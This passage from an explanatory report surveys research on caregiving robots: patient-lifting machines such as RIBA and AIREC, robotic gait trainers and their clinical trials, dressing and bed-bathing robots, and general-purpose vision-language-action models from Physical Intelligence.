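By the 2018 financial year, 36 of Japan's 47 prefectures subsidised robots for nursing homes, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). The usual subsidy was half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. Vogt and König's *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* reports that, on visits in 2019, they found care facilities still introducing such devices only reluctantly. Reuters' *Ageing Japan* reports that the robots at Shin-tomi, a Tokyo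 nursing home that had bought many with public help, had reduced neither staff costs nor working hours.

A lift's distance from the bed may matter as much as its price. A Dutch study found that, in transfers where guidelines called for a lift, staff did without one 28% of the time in nursing homes and 57% of the time in hospitals. About nine in ten of these staff said the lift was not near the bed. A trained policy cannot help when the lift is in the corridor, but it could help with the fitting, which takes skill and which Hug leaves entirely to the carer. Researchers have tried for years to build robots that do the fitting themselves.

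### Arms that feel the patient

RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, developed the robot RIBA around 2008. It lifts people with two thick, padded arms that go under the back and knees, and it has a bear's face meant to put patients at ease. In 2011 its successor, RIBA-II, entered the Guinness records as the first robot prototype able to lift a patient from a bed or a wheelchair, according to APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

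RIBA's arms have touch sensors under a soft covering. The carer can press on an arm to guide it, and the sensors register where the patient's body rests, so the software can correct a hold that is slipping to one side. ROBEAR, which RIKEN presented in 2015, had rubber touch sensors and sensors that measured the turning force in its joints. Its gearing let the arms yield more easily when a patient pushed against them. It weighed 140 kilograms, compared with 230 for RIBA-II, and remained a research machine.

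Touch sensing lets a robot correct a lift in progress, but the corrections follow programmed rules, and somebody still has to plan the lift. Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2024) criticise such robots in *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention* because carers must set the position, direction and speed of the motion by hand.

### AIREC and the part that learning plays

Miyake and several of his co-authors work at Waseda University in Tokyo on AIREC ("AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care"), a 150-kilogram humanoid on a wheeled base. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) describes a February 2025 demonstration in which the robot put one hand on a man's knee and another on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side. Carers turn people this way to change a nappy or prevent bedsores.

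The team's published method for this movement is a fairly elaborate form of rule-based adaptation, in which the software calculates the motion instead of learning it. In *It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues use a trained pose-finding program to locate 33 points on the person's body and a depth camera to measure how far away they are. The software then treats the surface where the body meets the mattress as part of a cone. It calculates how this cone would roll through 90 degrees, which gives the path that the knee and shoulder should follow, and the robot's arms push along that path. A second calculation balances the turning forces on the upper and lower body, and predicts that the shoulder needs less force if the knee starts to turn first.

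The robot turned all six test mannequins, which differed in size and weight. The researchers then repeated the movement on seven volunteers aged from their twenties to their sixties. They compared three versions, in which the robot turned the knee by 0, 15 or 30 degrees before it began to push the shoulder. They abandoned the 0-degree version, in which the robot pushed knee and shoulder together, because some volunteers reported pain. The calculation had correctly predicted that this version would need more force at the shoulder. It did not account for the other complaints, such as the robot's fingers catching on the shoulder as the hand went in, or the shoulder being pressed down as it turned.

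Matsumura and colleagues propose covering the hand with a more slippery material and approaching from the side of the shoulder instead of from above. Neither requires a learning robot, since the new approach only means changing the programmed path. Health professionals who took part also warned that people who need frequent turning often have stiff, shortened joints or fragile skin, but none of the reported tests included such patients.

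AIREC uses a learned policy to raise someone from lying towards sitting. The robot has to slide its left hand under the neck and behind the back, out of its own camera's view, and then push hard in the right direction. Miyake and colleagues trained the policy by imitation. An operator in a motion-capture suit teleoperated the robot nine times, three at each of three bed heights. The arms were soft for the reach (3 newtons moved a hand by one centimetre) and stiffer for the lift (8 newtons for the same distance).

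Twenty times a second, the trained network receives a small camera image and the angles and torques of 14 arm joints. It predicts the next image, angles and torques, and the arms move to the predicted angles. Training reduced the squared difference between these predictions and the recordings. The network also learned how much weight to give the joint readings, because a force at the wrist that is necessary during the lift is a mistake during the reach.

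The policy succeeded in all 30 reaches and all 30 lifts at the bed heights used in the demonstrations. At three other heights, it succeeded in 29 of 30 reaches and 27 of 30 lifts. A similar network that did not weight the joint readings failed every reach, typically by hitting the mannequin's head.

The new bed heights were only three centimetres from the old ones, though, and the mannequin was always the same. It weighed 8 kilograms, while an adult's upper body alone weighs several times that. A written rule might also handle bed height, as it does table height for the feeding arm, but the researchers compared their policy only with another trained one. *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025) later trained a single network on both raising and wiping, with nine demonstrations of each task and, again, a mannequin.

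*Into My Arms* (2026) reports that AIREC has also moved a dummy from a bed into a wheelchair without human help. According to APPSO, the researchers used reinforcement learning in simulation to find the movements, then had the real robot replay them "open loop", without using sensor readings to correct its path. The lift is therefore a fixed program in use, although a learning algorithm worked out the motion. The dummy was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms, and the team had loosely tied its wrists and knees to make it easier to control. The robot's shoulders are too weak to lift a person heavier than about 50 kilograms.

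AIREC has turned living people with a calculated motion, while lifting motions learned through training have been used only on dummies. Giulia De Togni, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reports in Asia Times that she watched engineers in a Tokyo laboratory test a humanoid that lifts a mannequin from a bed. They had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. She adds that many of the robots she saw in Japan worked in cleared rooms with engineers standing by, and that some were partly or wholly remote-controlled.

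### Artificial patients

Dummies, like simulation, keep a robot's early mistakes away from people, but it is less clear how much a robot can learn from them about handling a living body. In *Handling Comparison between a Human and a Patient Simulator*, Kowalski, Gliesche and colleagues had a nurse stand on a force-measuring platform and move an 80-kilogram rescue dummy up the bed five times, turning it to one side and then the other. She did the same with a person of almost exactly the same weight. On average, turning the dummy towards her took 1.28 times as much force as turning the person, and turning it away took 2.74 times as much.

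A dummy of realistic weight can therefore be harder to move than a person, perhaps because its joints bend less freely. Kowalski and colleagues suggest making dummies more mobile or lighter. This partly justifies using a light dummy, but not one of 8 or 15 kilograms. The comparison also involved only one nurse, one person and one task.

They also tested whether a small robot arm could help with the pushing. The arm can lift only 7 kilograms, but in all eight tries it pushed the 80-kilogram dummy about 10 centimetres across the mattress. Weight matters much less when the bed carries it, which helps explain why AIREC could turn adults it could not have lifted. It was unclear how hard a robot may push a patient on purpose. Lacking a better guide, the researchers referred to limits for accidental collisions between robots and workers, such as 210 newtons at the shoulder and 65 at the face.

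*Physical Twins* (Peiros, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a better stand-in for one joint, an artificial shoulder that can rise, roll forward and turn much as a real one does. Motors resist the movement where tendons and soft tissue would. Researchers can program how far the shoulder moves. They might make it stop halfway up, as a real one might after a stroke, let a robot arm discover that limit by trial and error, and then set a different one. The motors also record the load on the joint, which nobody can measure directly inside a living shoulder.

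This could make reinforcement learning possible on hardware without risking injury to a person's arm. Peiros and colleagues particularly want robots to train on limits typical of muscular dystrophy and similar conditions, since models of an average body fit these patients badly. But their device reproduces only the shoulder, at forces small enough for a laboratory. Simulating a joint's resistance would not reveal problems such as fingers catching on skin, which happened with AIREC's volunteers.

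### Fixed steps and a band of freedom

Walking training has much better evidence from patients. The best-known machine is the Lokomat, from the Swiss company Hocoma. A harness carries part of the patient's weight above a treadmill, and motorised braces move the hips and knees through a stored walking pattern. A therapist first adjusts the pattern, including the stride length, to suit the patient. In the original mode, the motors then hold the legs to that pattern whatever the patient does.

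This guarantees a regular step, but patients can let the robot do the work. A patient who tries to step a little earlier or higher also meets resistance, although variation of this kind is normal in walking. Engineers responded with "assist-as-needed" control, which leaves the leg alone as long as it stays near the path. Let d be the distance between the foot and the planned path, and b the width of an allowed band on either side of it. The helping force F, which points back towards the path, is

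F = 0 if d ≤ b

F = k(d − b) if d > b

where k sets how steeply the help grows. Suppose b is 2 centimetres and k is 5 newtons per centimetre. The table compares this with a stiff controller that has no band and pulls with 50 newtons per centimetre. The numbers are only illustrative, and the Lokomat works with joint angles and turning forces, but the principle is the same.

| Distance from the path | Stiff controller | Assist-as-needed |
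|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 50 N | 0 N |
| 2 cm | 100 N | 0 N |
| 3 cm | 150 N | 5 N |
| 6 cm | 300 N | 20 N |

This is rule-based adaptation, because nothing in the formula is learned. Some versions also change k between steps. For example, the robot might multiply k by 0.9 after every step and add 0.2 for each centimetre by which the foot left the band. Ten steps within the band would lower k from 5 to about 1.7, so the patient would have to do more. A step that strays 4 centimetres outside the band would raise k from 5 to 5.3. This is close to learning during use, but only k changes, and testers can check the machine at the lowest and highest values of k.

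### Robots against therapists

Two American trials lowered early expectations for the Lokomat. Hornby, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Enhanced Gait-Related Improvements After Therapist- Versus Robotic-Assisted Locomotor Training*, studied 48 people who could already walk but had long-standing effects of a stroke. Each had twelve half-hour sessions on a treadmill, either with the robot guiding both legs or with a therapist helping by hand. Those who trained with the therapist gained more walking speed and could stand longer on the weaker leg during a step.

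Hidler, Nichols and colleagues (2009), in *Multicenter Randomized Clinical Trial Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Lokomat in Subacute Stroke*, followed 63 people who had had a stroke less than six months earlier. Each received 24 one-hour sessions of either Lokomat training or conventional walking training. The conventional group improved more in walking speed and distance, and was still ahead three months later.

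The robots' fixed programs may not explain these results. In the trial by Hornby and colleagues, the therapist helped only as needed while the robot guided every step, so the comparison resembles the one in the table. But the therapist could also encourage the patient and notice tiredness, and the robot's braces and frame restrict side-to-side hip movement whatever software is running. The trial cannot separate these influences. Neither trial included a robot with a trained policy, so they offer no evidence on whether learning would have done better.

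The pooled evidence is more favourable to the machines. *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke* (2025), the latest edition of a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, covers 101 trials with 4,224 participants. People who trained with a machine in addition to physiotherapy had 1.65 times the odds of walking independently at the end (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.25). If 50 of 100 people would walk independently without the machine, an odds ratio of 1.65 means about 62 would with it. The reviewers themselves estimate that nine people must train with a machine for one more to walk independently.

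Walking speed rose by only 0.05 metres a second more than in the comparison groups, and the distance walked in six minutes rose by only 11 metres more. The reviewers consider both differences too small to count as an improvement. It is uncertain whether the gain in independence lasts, because only eight trials with 569 people measured it after the training ended, and their combined result is compatible with no benefit.

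These findings can be reconciled with the two American trials, because it is easier for a machine to improve results by adding practice to physiotherapy than by replacing a therapist, and people who can already walk have less to gain from a machine that makes stepping possible. An earlier edition of the review, *Electromechanical‐assisted training for walking after stroke* (Mehrholz, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), concluded that people who could not yet walk, and those in the first three months after a stroke, seemed to benefit most. A robot that holds the legs to a fixed path may help them because they cannot take a step on their own.

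The review pools different machines, including some that move the feet on driven plates and others that move the legs with braces, and compares them with physiotherapy or usual care, so it does not rank controllers. A trial of controllers would have to change only the software and keep the machine, the patients and the hours of training the same.

*Patient-Cooperative Control Increases Active Participation of Individuals with SCI* (Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener, 2010) compared four kinds of control in a single session. Eleven people with incomplete spinal cord injuries walked in the same Lokomat under each kind, in random order. One mode kept the leg near the path but let the patient decide the timing, with extra support that the researchers adjusted to each person. Muscle activity and heart rate were higher in this mode than in the original fixed mode, and the steps varied more. Another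 mode made the motors springier but kept the fixed timing, and it did not significantly raise muscle activity or heart rate. Freedom of timing may therefore matter as much as how gently the robot guides the leg. The patients worked harder when they controlled the timing, which is the aim of assist-as-needed control, but one session does not establish whether they would walk better after weeks of training this way.

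In *Implications of Assist-as-Needed Robotic Step Training after a Complete Spinal Cord Injury*, Cai, Fong and colleagues (2006) compared methods of robotic training over weeks in mice with severed spinal cords. Mice whose robot allowed some deviation from a fixed path, while keeping the hind legs in step with each other, recovered more and steadier steps than mice whose robot held them to the path.

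## Dressing and washing

The Lokomat's braces hold the patient's legs, so the sensors in its joints always register where the legs are. A robot that pulls on a sleeve holds only the cloth, so its joint sensors don't register where the arm is. The sleeve always goes over the hand, along the forearm, round the elbow and up to the shoulder, so the job may still look suited to a stored path. *One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites an American study in which 92% of nursing home residents and people receiving care at home needed help with dressing.

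A stored path fails partly because of the cloth. A cardigan can fold in countless ways and folds differently each time the gripper pulls, so its shape can't be described in a few numbers the way a spoon's position and tilt can be described in six. A wide, short-sleeved hospital gown also needs a different path from a narrow, long-sleeved jacket. As the sleeve goes on, it may block the camera's view of the elbow just when the gripper has to turn there. The person also moves, perhaps because the arm is tired or itches.

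### From camera points to a small pull

The robot that Wang and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University starts with the shoulder opening of the garment in its gripper. The person raises the right arm and holds it still while a depth camera records the arm as a set of points in space. The software keeps these points for the whole trial because the sleeve will cover the arm.

At each step, the camera records the garment again and the software picks out its points by colour. The software adds one point for the gripper and labels every point as arm, garment or gripper. A neural network uses the labelled points to calculate the gripper's next movement, which consists of a shift along each of three axes and a rotation about each. The researchers fixed one of the rotations at zero because the task does not need it. The arm then makes this small movement, and the cycle repeats up to 75 times.

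Nobody wrote the path. The policy came from reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward that depends mainly on how far the sleeve has got. Before the sleeve is on the forearm, the reward is

r = −(distance from the centre of the sleeve opening to the fingers)

so it rises towards zero as the opening approaches the hand. After that it is

r = (covered length below the elbow) + 5 × (covered length above the elbow)

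If the hand and forearm together measure 40 centimetres, a sleeve that stops at the elbow scores 40, and one that gets 4 centimetres further scores 60. Each centimetre past the elbow counts five times, which encourages the policy to turn there instead of continuing straight. Smaller penalties apply if the simulated force is too high, if the gripper comes within a centimetre of the arm, or if the garment moves too far from the arm. The software needs the exact position of the cloth to calculate this score, and only a simulator provides that.

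Training used five garments and simulated bodies of different sizes, with 50 arm poses in each of 27 ranges. The researchers kept a tenth of the resulting 6,750 combinations for testing. A single policy trained on all the poses covered only 34% of the upper arm, possibly because the right movement for one pose can be wrong for another. Wang and colleagues then trained a separate policy for each range and a final policy to imitate all 27, which raised the figure to 68%. They also removed or distorted some of the simulated cloth points during training to prepare the policy for imperfect camera images, and kept the policy fixed after training.

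The researchers tested rule-based adaptation in the same simulator. Software measured the arm and planned a route along it under written constraints. This route covered 32% of the upper arm. It worked well when the arm was fairly straight and worse when the shoulder or elbow bent sharply. The trained policy did better, but the policy trained on all poses at once barely outperformed the written route, so the training method mattered a great deal. The researchers did not test the written route on people.

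### How far the sleeve got

The robot dressed 17 people aged 19 to 29 in five garments, from a sleeveless vest to a long-sleeved cardigan, while they held an arm in one of five poses. In 425 trials with the frozen policy, the garment covered 86% of the arm on average. Another 85 trials used the policy trained on all poses at once.

Wang and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the garment reached a marker 80% of the way up the upper arm. The better policy covered 86% of the arm but succeeded in only 57% of trials, so a carer would have had to finish pulling up the sleeve in more than four trials out of ten. The weaker policy covered 63% of the arm but reached the marker in only about 1% of its trials, because a sleeve that stops near the elbow has already covered much of the arm.

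The better policy had succeeded in all 50 trials on a mannequin, but its success rate on people was lower, even in the pose that resembled the mannequin's. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because some real arms differed too much from the simulated ones and because people moved slightly without noticing.

In some failures the gripper moved up and down without advancing. In others the sleeve caught on the arm, usually because the gripper was too high or had turned too early at the elbow, or because the person had moved too much. The trained policy did worst in the pose with sharp bends at the shoulder and elbow, which was also the weak point of the written route.

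### Snags that a camera misses

Simulated garments stretched more and slid more easily than the real ones. If the gripper pulls too high above the arm, a simulated sleeve stretches and goes on anyway, but a real sleeve catches. This is hard to see on camera because a caught sleeve can look much like one that is still sliding, and the cloth hides the place where it has caught. The force on the gripper changes when the sleeve catches, but the policy did not receive force readings.

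Simulators calculate the forces between cloth and body too crudely, so training with simulated force would not have solved the problem. Researchers had earlier tuned a simulator to match a particular garment on a body in a fixed pose, but it still made large errors when the garment deformed in new ways.

In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined a policy trained in simulation with a second network trained on force data from 264 trials with 11 volunteers. The second network uses the camera's point cloud and the last five force readings to predict how hard the garment will press on the person after a proposed movement.

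At each step the robot generates a set of possible movements, mostly from the vision policy. It discards any with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons, then makes the remaining movement the vision policy rates highest. If every movement exceeds the threshold, which happened in about 4% of steps, it makes the one with the lowest predicted force. The robot therefore applies a programmed threshold to a learned prediction. This lets it choose a gentler movement and continue, whereas the force limit ended a trial at 15 newtons.

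Ten new people aged 19 to 36 took part in 240 trials, divided equally among three versions of the controller. The version with the force filter covered 81% of the arm, while vision alone and vision with occasional random movements each covered 71%. Its force exceeded the threshold by an average of 0.09 newtons, compared with more than 0.3 newtons for each of the others.

In simulation, the filter slightly reduced coverage, from 77% to 74%. Sun and colleagues attribute the opposite result with real sleeves to snagging, which simulated sleeves rarely do. Avoiding high forces made dressing gentler and also kept the real sleeves from catching, which helped the robot finish.

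### When the arm moves

In both of these studies, people had to hold their arm still. Wang and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable, citing an earlier dressing study that included people with impairments. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, points out that people with impaired mobility often struggle to keep an arm in a convenient position for long. Even among the young volunteers in the first study, most had sore arms after 30 trials.

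Hao and colleagues trained a vision policy in simulation on whatever part of the arm was visible. They no longer used a recording of the whole arm, because it becomes wrong once the arm moves. The simulated arms were still motionless, because the simulator could not handle cloth on a moving arm. The researchers then recorded 192 real trials in which eight people moved their arms, and retrained the policy on those recordings with force as an extra input.

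The retraining needed a score for dressing progress, but nobody had exact cloth positions for the real trials. The researchers had a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text, compare 4,000 pairs of images and judge which one showed the jacket further on. For another 4,000 pairs, they assumed that the later image showed more progress. A network trained on both sets supplied the score, and strong forces lowered the score. The retraining took place before the tests, so the policy was still frozen and did not learn during them.

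Twelve people aged 21 to 39 tested the policy in two new garments with long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch. They waved, scratched their heads or used a phone, and in some trials they improvised. Over 168 trials the policy covered 85% of the arm on average, and more than 90% when people waved or used a phone. When they lowered the arm, coverage fell to 60%. The sleeve then hid nearly all of the arm from the camera, and some people pulled the garment and the gripper down hard. The garments in the training recordings had wide or stretchy sleeves, so the policy probably had little practice with such pulls.

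The other 96 trials tested the vision-only policy and the earlier force filter. Both covered less of the arm than the new policy, and participants rated them lower overall. But participants did not rate the new policy significantly higher than vision alone for coping with arm movement, which was the purpose of the retraining. The force filter had barely helped in a separate simulation with moving arms, because it is hard to predict the force of the next movement without knowing where the arm will be. It covered 37% of the upper arm, compared with 36% for vision alone and 64% for the new policy.

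Each step took about a second, so a single sleeve could take 80 seconds. Most of the delay came from the software that outlines the garment in the image.

A team based mainly at Hong Kong Polytechnic University handles arm movement with a written rule. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, trained a policy by imitation, using demonstrations with a still arm. While the robot works, its software compares the bare skin just ahead of the sleeve from one camera image to the next and calculates how that patch has moved. It then moves the gripper's next target in the same way, up to a limit. If the arm shifts without turning, the rule is approximately

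new target = old target + λ × shift, with λ = min(1, ρ / size of the shift)

where ρ is the largest correction allowed. With ρ at 2 centimetres, a 1-centimetre shift of the arm moves the target by 1 centimetre, but a 5-centimetre shift moves it by only 2, so the gripper does not jerk after the arm. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The policy supplies new movements 15 times a second, and the correction has to run more than 50 times a second.

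Nine people tried this system with three types of garment and six patterns of arm movement. The team reports that it pulled the garments further on, let people move more freely and was more comfortable than the alternatives tested. The robot can therefore follow a moving arm without its policy having to learn about arm movement, at least while some skin ahead of the sleeve remains visible. The system does not use force readings, which the team suggests adding later. Hao and colleagues used different participants, garments and movements, so the two sets of results do not show which approach is better.

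In all four studies, the task is to put one sleeve on one arm, with the garment already in the gripper. Wang and colleagues also trained simulated robots to dress both arms of a person in a fixed pose, and *Wearing A Coat* (2026) addresses two-armed dressing with simulated clothing. Pulling a T-shirt over someone's head is harder still, and Wang and colleagues left it for later work.

### Washing with written strokes

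A washing robot needs to distinguish dry, soapy and wet skin. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes a bed-bathing robot from Cornell University that washes, rinses and dries a forearm. An overhead camera locates the person's joints, and the robot's arm moves above the forearm and takes a colour picture and a heat picture. A trained network then marks each part of the image as background, dry skin, water or soap.

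The heat picture helps because a thin film of water is nearly invisible on skin but usually has a different temperature. Madan and colleagues trained the network on nearly 1,400 pairs of pictures, some of human arms and some of a heated mannequin arm painted in six skin tones. They scored it by how well the areas it marked overlapped with areas marked by hand. For water, a network using colour alone scored 75%. The best design with heat pictures scored 79%, which rose to 89% when the researchers trained it first on coarse heat pictures and then on sharper ones.

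The strokes are programmed motion primitives, based on nursing guidance and checked by occupational therapists. The tool washes by moving up and down the arm with steady force, rinses in straight strokes that all run the same way, and dries by patting, because rubbing can damage fragile skin. Software fits each pattern to the area that needs treatment, a behaviour tree selects the next step, and a conventional controller regulates the force. The sponge sits on springs, so it can tilt to follow the arm even when the force readings are inaccurate. The network that recognises water and soap is frozen, and the researchers set the force to suit the person before the test.

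Eleven people without mobility limitations (average age 24) and a 45-year-old who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years tried RABBIT. They rated comfort at 4.83 out of 5 and overall performance at 4.33. The participant with multiple sclerosis lay with the forearm turned in a way the researchers had not prepared for, but the robot still completed all three tasks. This result is encouraging for programmed strokes guided by learned perception of the skin, though it comes from only one person's forearm.

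That participant complained mainly that soap and water remained underneath the arm. The robot would have to lift the arm to remove them, so a better stroke would not fix this. RABBIT also plans its strokes from a single picture and does not correct the plan if the arm trembles. Madan and colleagues suggest that a trained policy using vision and touch could eventually respond to such movements. A written correction like the one from Hong Kong might also help.

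### Learning which contacts matter most

A robot washing someone's far arm may have to reach across the body, with its forearm resting on the person's belly. Easing the pressure on the belly can increase it on the shoulder or pull the sponge off its path. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns how to rank these conflicting goals for each person.

One goal is to follow the wiping path. Each body part that the robot touches adds another, which is to keep the force there below a comfort threshold. The controller combines the goals as

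τ = τ₁ + N₂τ₂ + N₃τ₃ + …

where τ₁ is the set of turning forces in the robot's joints that serves the top goal, τ₂ serves the second, and so on. N₂ removes from τ₂ everything that would disturb the first goal, and N₃ removes from τ₃ everything that would disturb either of the first two. The robot can, for example, protect the belly first and follow the wiping path only as far as that allows.

The starting thresholds come from a survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. They marked where on a drawing of the body they would accept a robot's touch. For each body part the threshold is

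0.7 × (force at which it starts to hurt) × (how often people chose it, relative to the most popular part)

The threshold is 70% of the pain limit for the body part people chose most often, and 35% for a part with the same pain limit that they chose half as often.

The person can then correct the robot in ordinary speech. The robot treats "My stomach hurts a bit" as a request to press a little less on the abdomen. It lowers the threshold, moves away from the body and simulates itself and the person in the same situation. In the simulation, it tries different rankings of its goals using a version of LinUCB, the rule the feeding arm used to choose its fork movements. This version fills the ranking one place at a time from the top, because each goal leaves less freedom for those below it. A ranking scores well if it protects the body part the person mentioned and keeps forces below the thresholds.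 The robot then returns and continues with the new ranking.

PrioriTouch therefore learns while working with a person, but first tests its options on a simulated body to avoid trying bad ones on the person. This requires a pause, which averaged 52 seconds and later fell to about 30. A more general form of reinforcement learning had not reduced the excess forces even after 20 minutes of training, so restricting the robot's choices seems to have been important. The method also depends on the accuracy of the simulated body. When Madan and colleagues made it less accurate, the robot needed about 12% more feedback.

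Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system while lying on a bed. The robot wiped coffee grounds off an arm and a leg along paths a person had produced by teleoperation. For comparison, it also used a written rule that ranked a body part higher when the force on it exceeded its threshold. Participants rated both from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Written rule | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
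| Cleaning performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight people preferred PrioriTouch. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. The participants found the written rule nearly as comfortable as PrioriTouch, and the difference in safety was also tiny. Madan and colleagues report no significance test for these ratings. In a simulated bed bath, the robot exceeded a threshold fewer times with learning than with the same written rule, and that difference was statistically significant. But the simulated people had fixed preferences and always gave feedback in the expected form.

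Speech also seems a sensible way to give the feedback. In a separate test, ten of 11 people aged 21 to 28 preferred describing how a contact felt to stating a change in newtons. But the robot would learn little from a person who cannot say what hurts, perhaps because of dementia.

### Where rules and instructions are enough

Dressing offers the best evidence that varied situations require learning. Nobody can list all the ways a sleeve may fold, and a camera cannot directly detect whether it has snagged. In simulation, the trained policy covered twice as much of the upper arm as the programmed route did, and learned force predictions improved the results on real people. But the Carnegie Mellon studies did not compare their policies with a simpler rule that eases the sleeve back and tries again when the force rises, which might prevent some of the same snags.

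Washing varies too, but the washing robot learned to recognise water and soap, while people programmed its strokes. Software can also measure an arm's movement and follow it with a rule, as the Hong Kong system does. People can state their preferences aloud, as with the feeding robot, which immediately lowers a threshold when someone asks for a lighter touch. PrioriTouch needs learning only because lowering the force in one place can raise it in another. With few contacts, a fixed ranking or a simple rule may be enough.

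Instructions can also reduce the variation before the robot starts. The written route worked well on a fairly straight arm, so a robot could ask the person to straighten their arm, or a carer could hold it in position. Some earlier dressing systems relied on such cooperation. This suits people who can follow the request and move their arm, but excludes many who most need help with dressing. If a carer has to hold the arm throughout, the robot saves them little work.

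The studies provide very little evidence about people who are disabled, frail or have dementia. The main tests of the three Carnegie Mellon systems, RABBIT and PrioriTouch had 59 participants in total. The reports describe only one participant, who had multiple sclerosis, as having an impairment, and none as frail or having dementia. The disabled people in the PrioriTouch survey answered questions about a drawing, and no robot touched them.

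This weakens the case for trained policies more than for programmed movements, because a policy depends on the bodies in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on simulated poses that spanned only 40 to 50 degrees in each of three joint angles, so the angle of an elbow stiffened by a stroke may fall outside that range. Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon expect their force network would work for older people if they trained it on data from older people, but have not yet tried this.

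## General-purpose robots in homes and care homes

The dressing policies from Carnegie Mellon can only pull a sleeve onto an arm. Someone who lives alone may need help with dozens of jobs, from laundry to clearing the table, and training a separate policy for each would be slow and expensive. Several companies are therefore each training one large model to do many jobs, often on many kinds of robot.

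General-purpose robots usually use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and outputs arm movements. Like the dressing robot's policy, the model is trained, but it is far larger and also takes an instruction in ordinary words, such as "fold the towel".

### From a request to a movement

The American company Physical Intelligence has published detailed accounts of its models. One of these, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), describes a model that joins two networks. The larger is Gemma 3, a Google model for pictures and text with four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smaller, called the "action expert", has 860 million parameters and produces the robot's movements.

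If someone asks for an espresso, the model receives the request as text, along with images from three cameras and the current positions of the arms. It first outputs the next step as a short text, such as "pick up the coffee cup". The action expert then produces a series of joint and gripper positions, 50 for each second of movement. Each series covers one second, according to *RL Token* by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues. The robot carries out only the first part, for example 0.4 seconds, before it takes new pictures and starts again.

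The action expert learns by a method known as flow matching. During training, software blends a recorded movement a with random numbers ω:

blend = ηa + (1 − η)ω

where η lies between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, the pictures and the text, and learns to predict the difference between ω and a. In use it starts from random numbers alone and removes the predicted difference in small steps until a usable movement remains. This suits demonstrations in which people did the same job in different ways, because an average of two good ways to grasp a shirt may be a bad one. The random start also means that the movement can vary even when the input does not.

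Training begins with pictures and text from the web and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The model learns to connect words with objects from the web data and objects with movements from the demonstrations, and it can sometimes combine the two in ways that nobody demonstrated. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a newer model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had collected no demonstrations of this task. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of it, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

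The same model folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding anything. Its success rate matched that of human operators who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots but were folding laundry with those arms for the first time. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company credits the training method more than the network design. People or software label each recording with details such as its speed and quality, so clumsy attempts can stay in the data without the robot copying them. When the robot is used, the instruction can then specify fast, high-quality work.

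### Why nobody can look up the next move

A carer could read a behaviour tree to find out what the robot will do if the cup is missing, but a vision-language-action model has no written rule to check. Its behaviour comes from nearly five billion numerical parameters, and engineers cannot identify the ones that make the arm stop when a hand is in the way.

The short text before each movement gives an observer some warning, for example if it reads "pick up the coffee cup" when the cup is full of hot coffee and somebody is drinking from it. But the text doesn't include the path, speed or force, and nothing guarantees that the movement will match it.

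Tracing a skill back to its source is also difficult. After a lot of searching, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some material in a public collection of robot data. It thinks web data probably contributed too. The recordings looked quite different from what the robot did with the sweet potato. A care home would struggle to list everything a robot might attempt, since even the developers have difficulty explaining why it could attempt a task after it has done so.

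### Practice and human corrections

Physical Intelligence says in *π*0.6* (2025) that imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time, but that success every time is very hard to achieve because small errors compound. The company's method, Recap, lets the robot practise and then retrains the model on the results.

The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake, which adds examples of how to recover. A second network then learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt costs many, so the estimated value V of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps still to go. For each stretch of movement, the software calculates the advantage:

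A = (points during the movement) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the network estimates that 1,000 steps remain in folding a shirt, and after another 50 steps it estimates 900. Then A = −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the shirt slips and the new estimate is 1,020 instead, then A = −50 − 1,020 + 1,000 = −70, so the robot is 70 steps behind. A negative value can reveal a bad grasp even if the resulting failure comes much later.

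Movements that score above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The model trains on both kinds, but when the robot is in use, it always receives the positive label. Human corrections are automatically labelled positive, which assumes that operators correct the robot well. Amin and colleagues concede that even experts are inconsistent and that taking over from the robot disrupts the task.

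For three tasks, they report how much practice went into two rounds of retraining.

| Task | Practice attempts | Attempts with human corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 50% more items an hour, over 90% success |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 1,920 | 720 | Twice as many boxes an hour, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 1,200 | 0 | 97% success |

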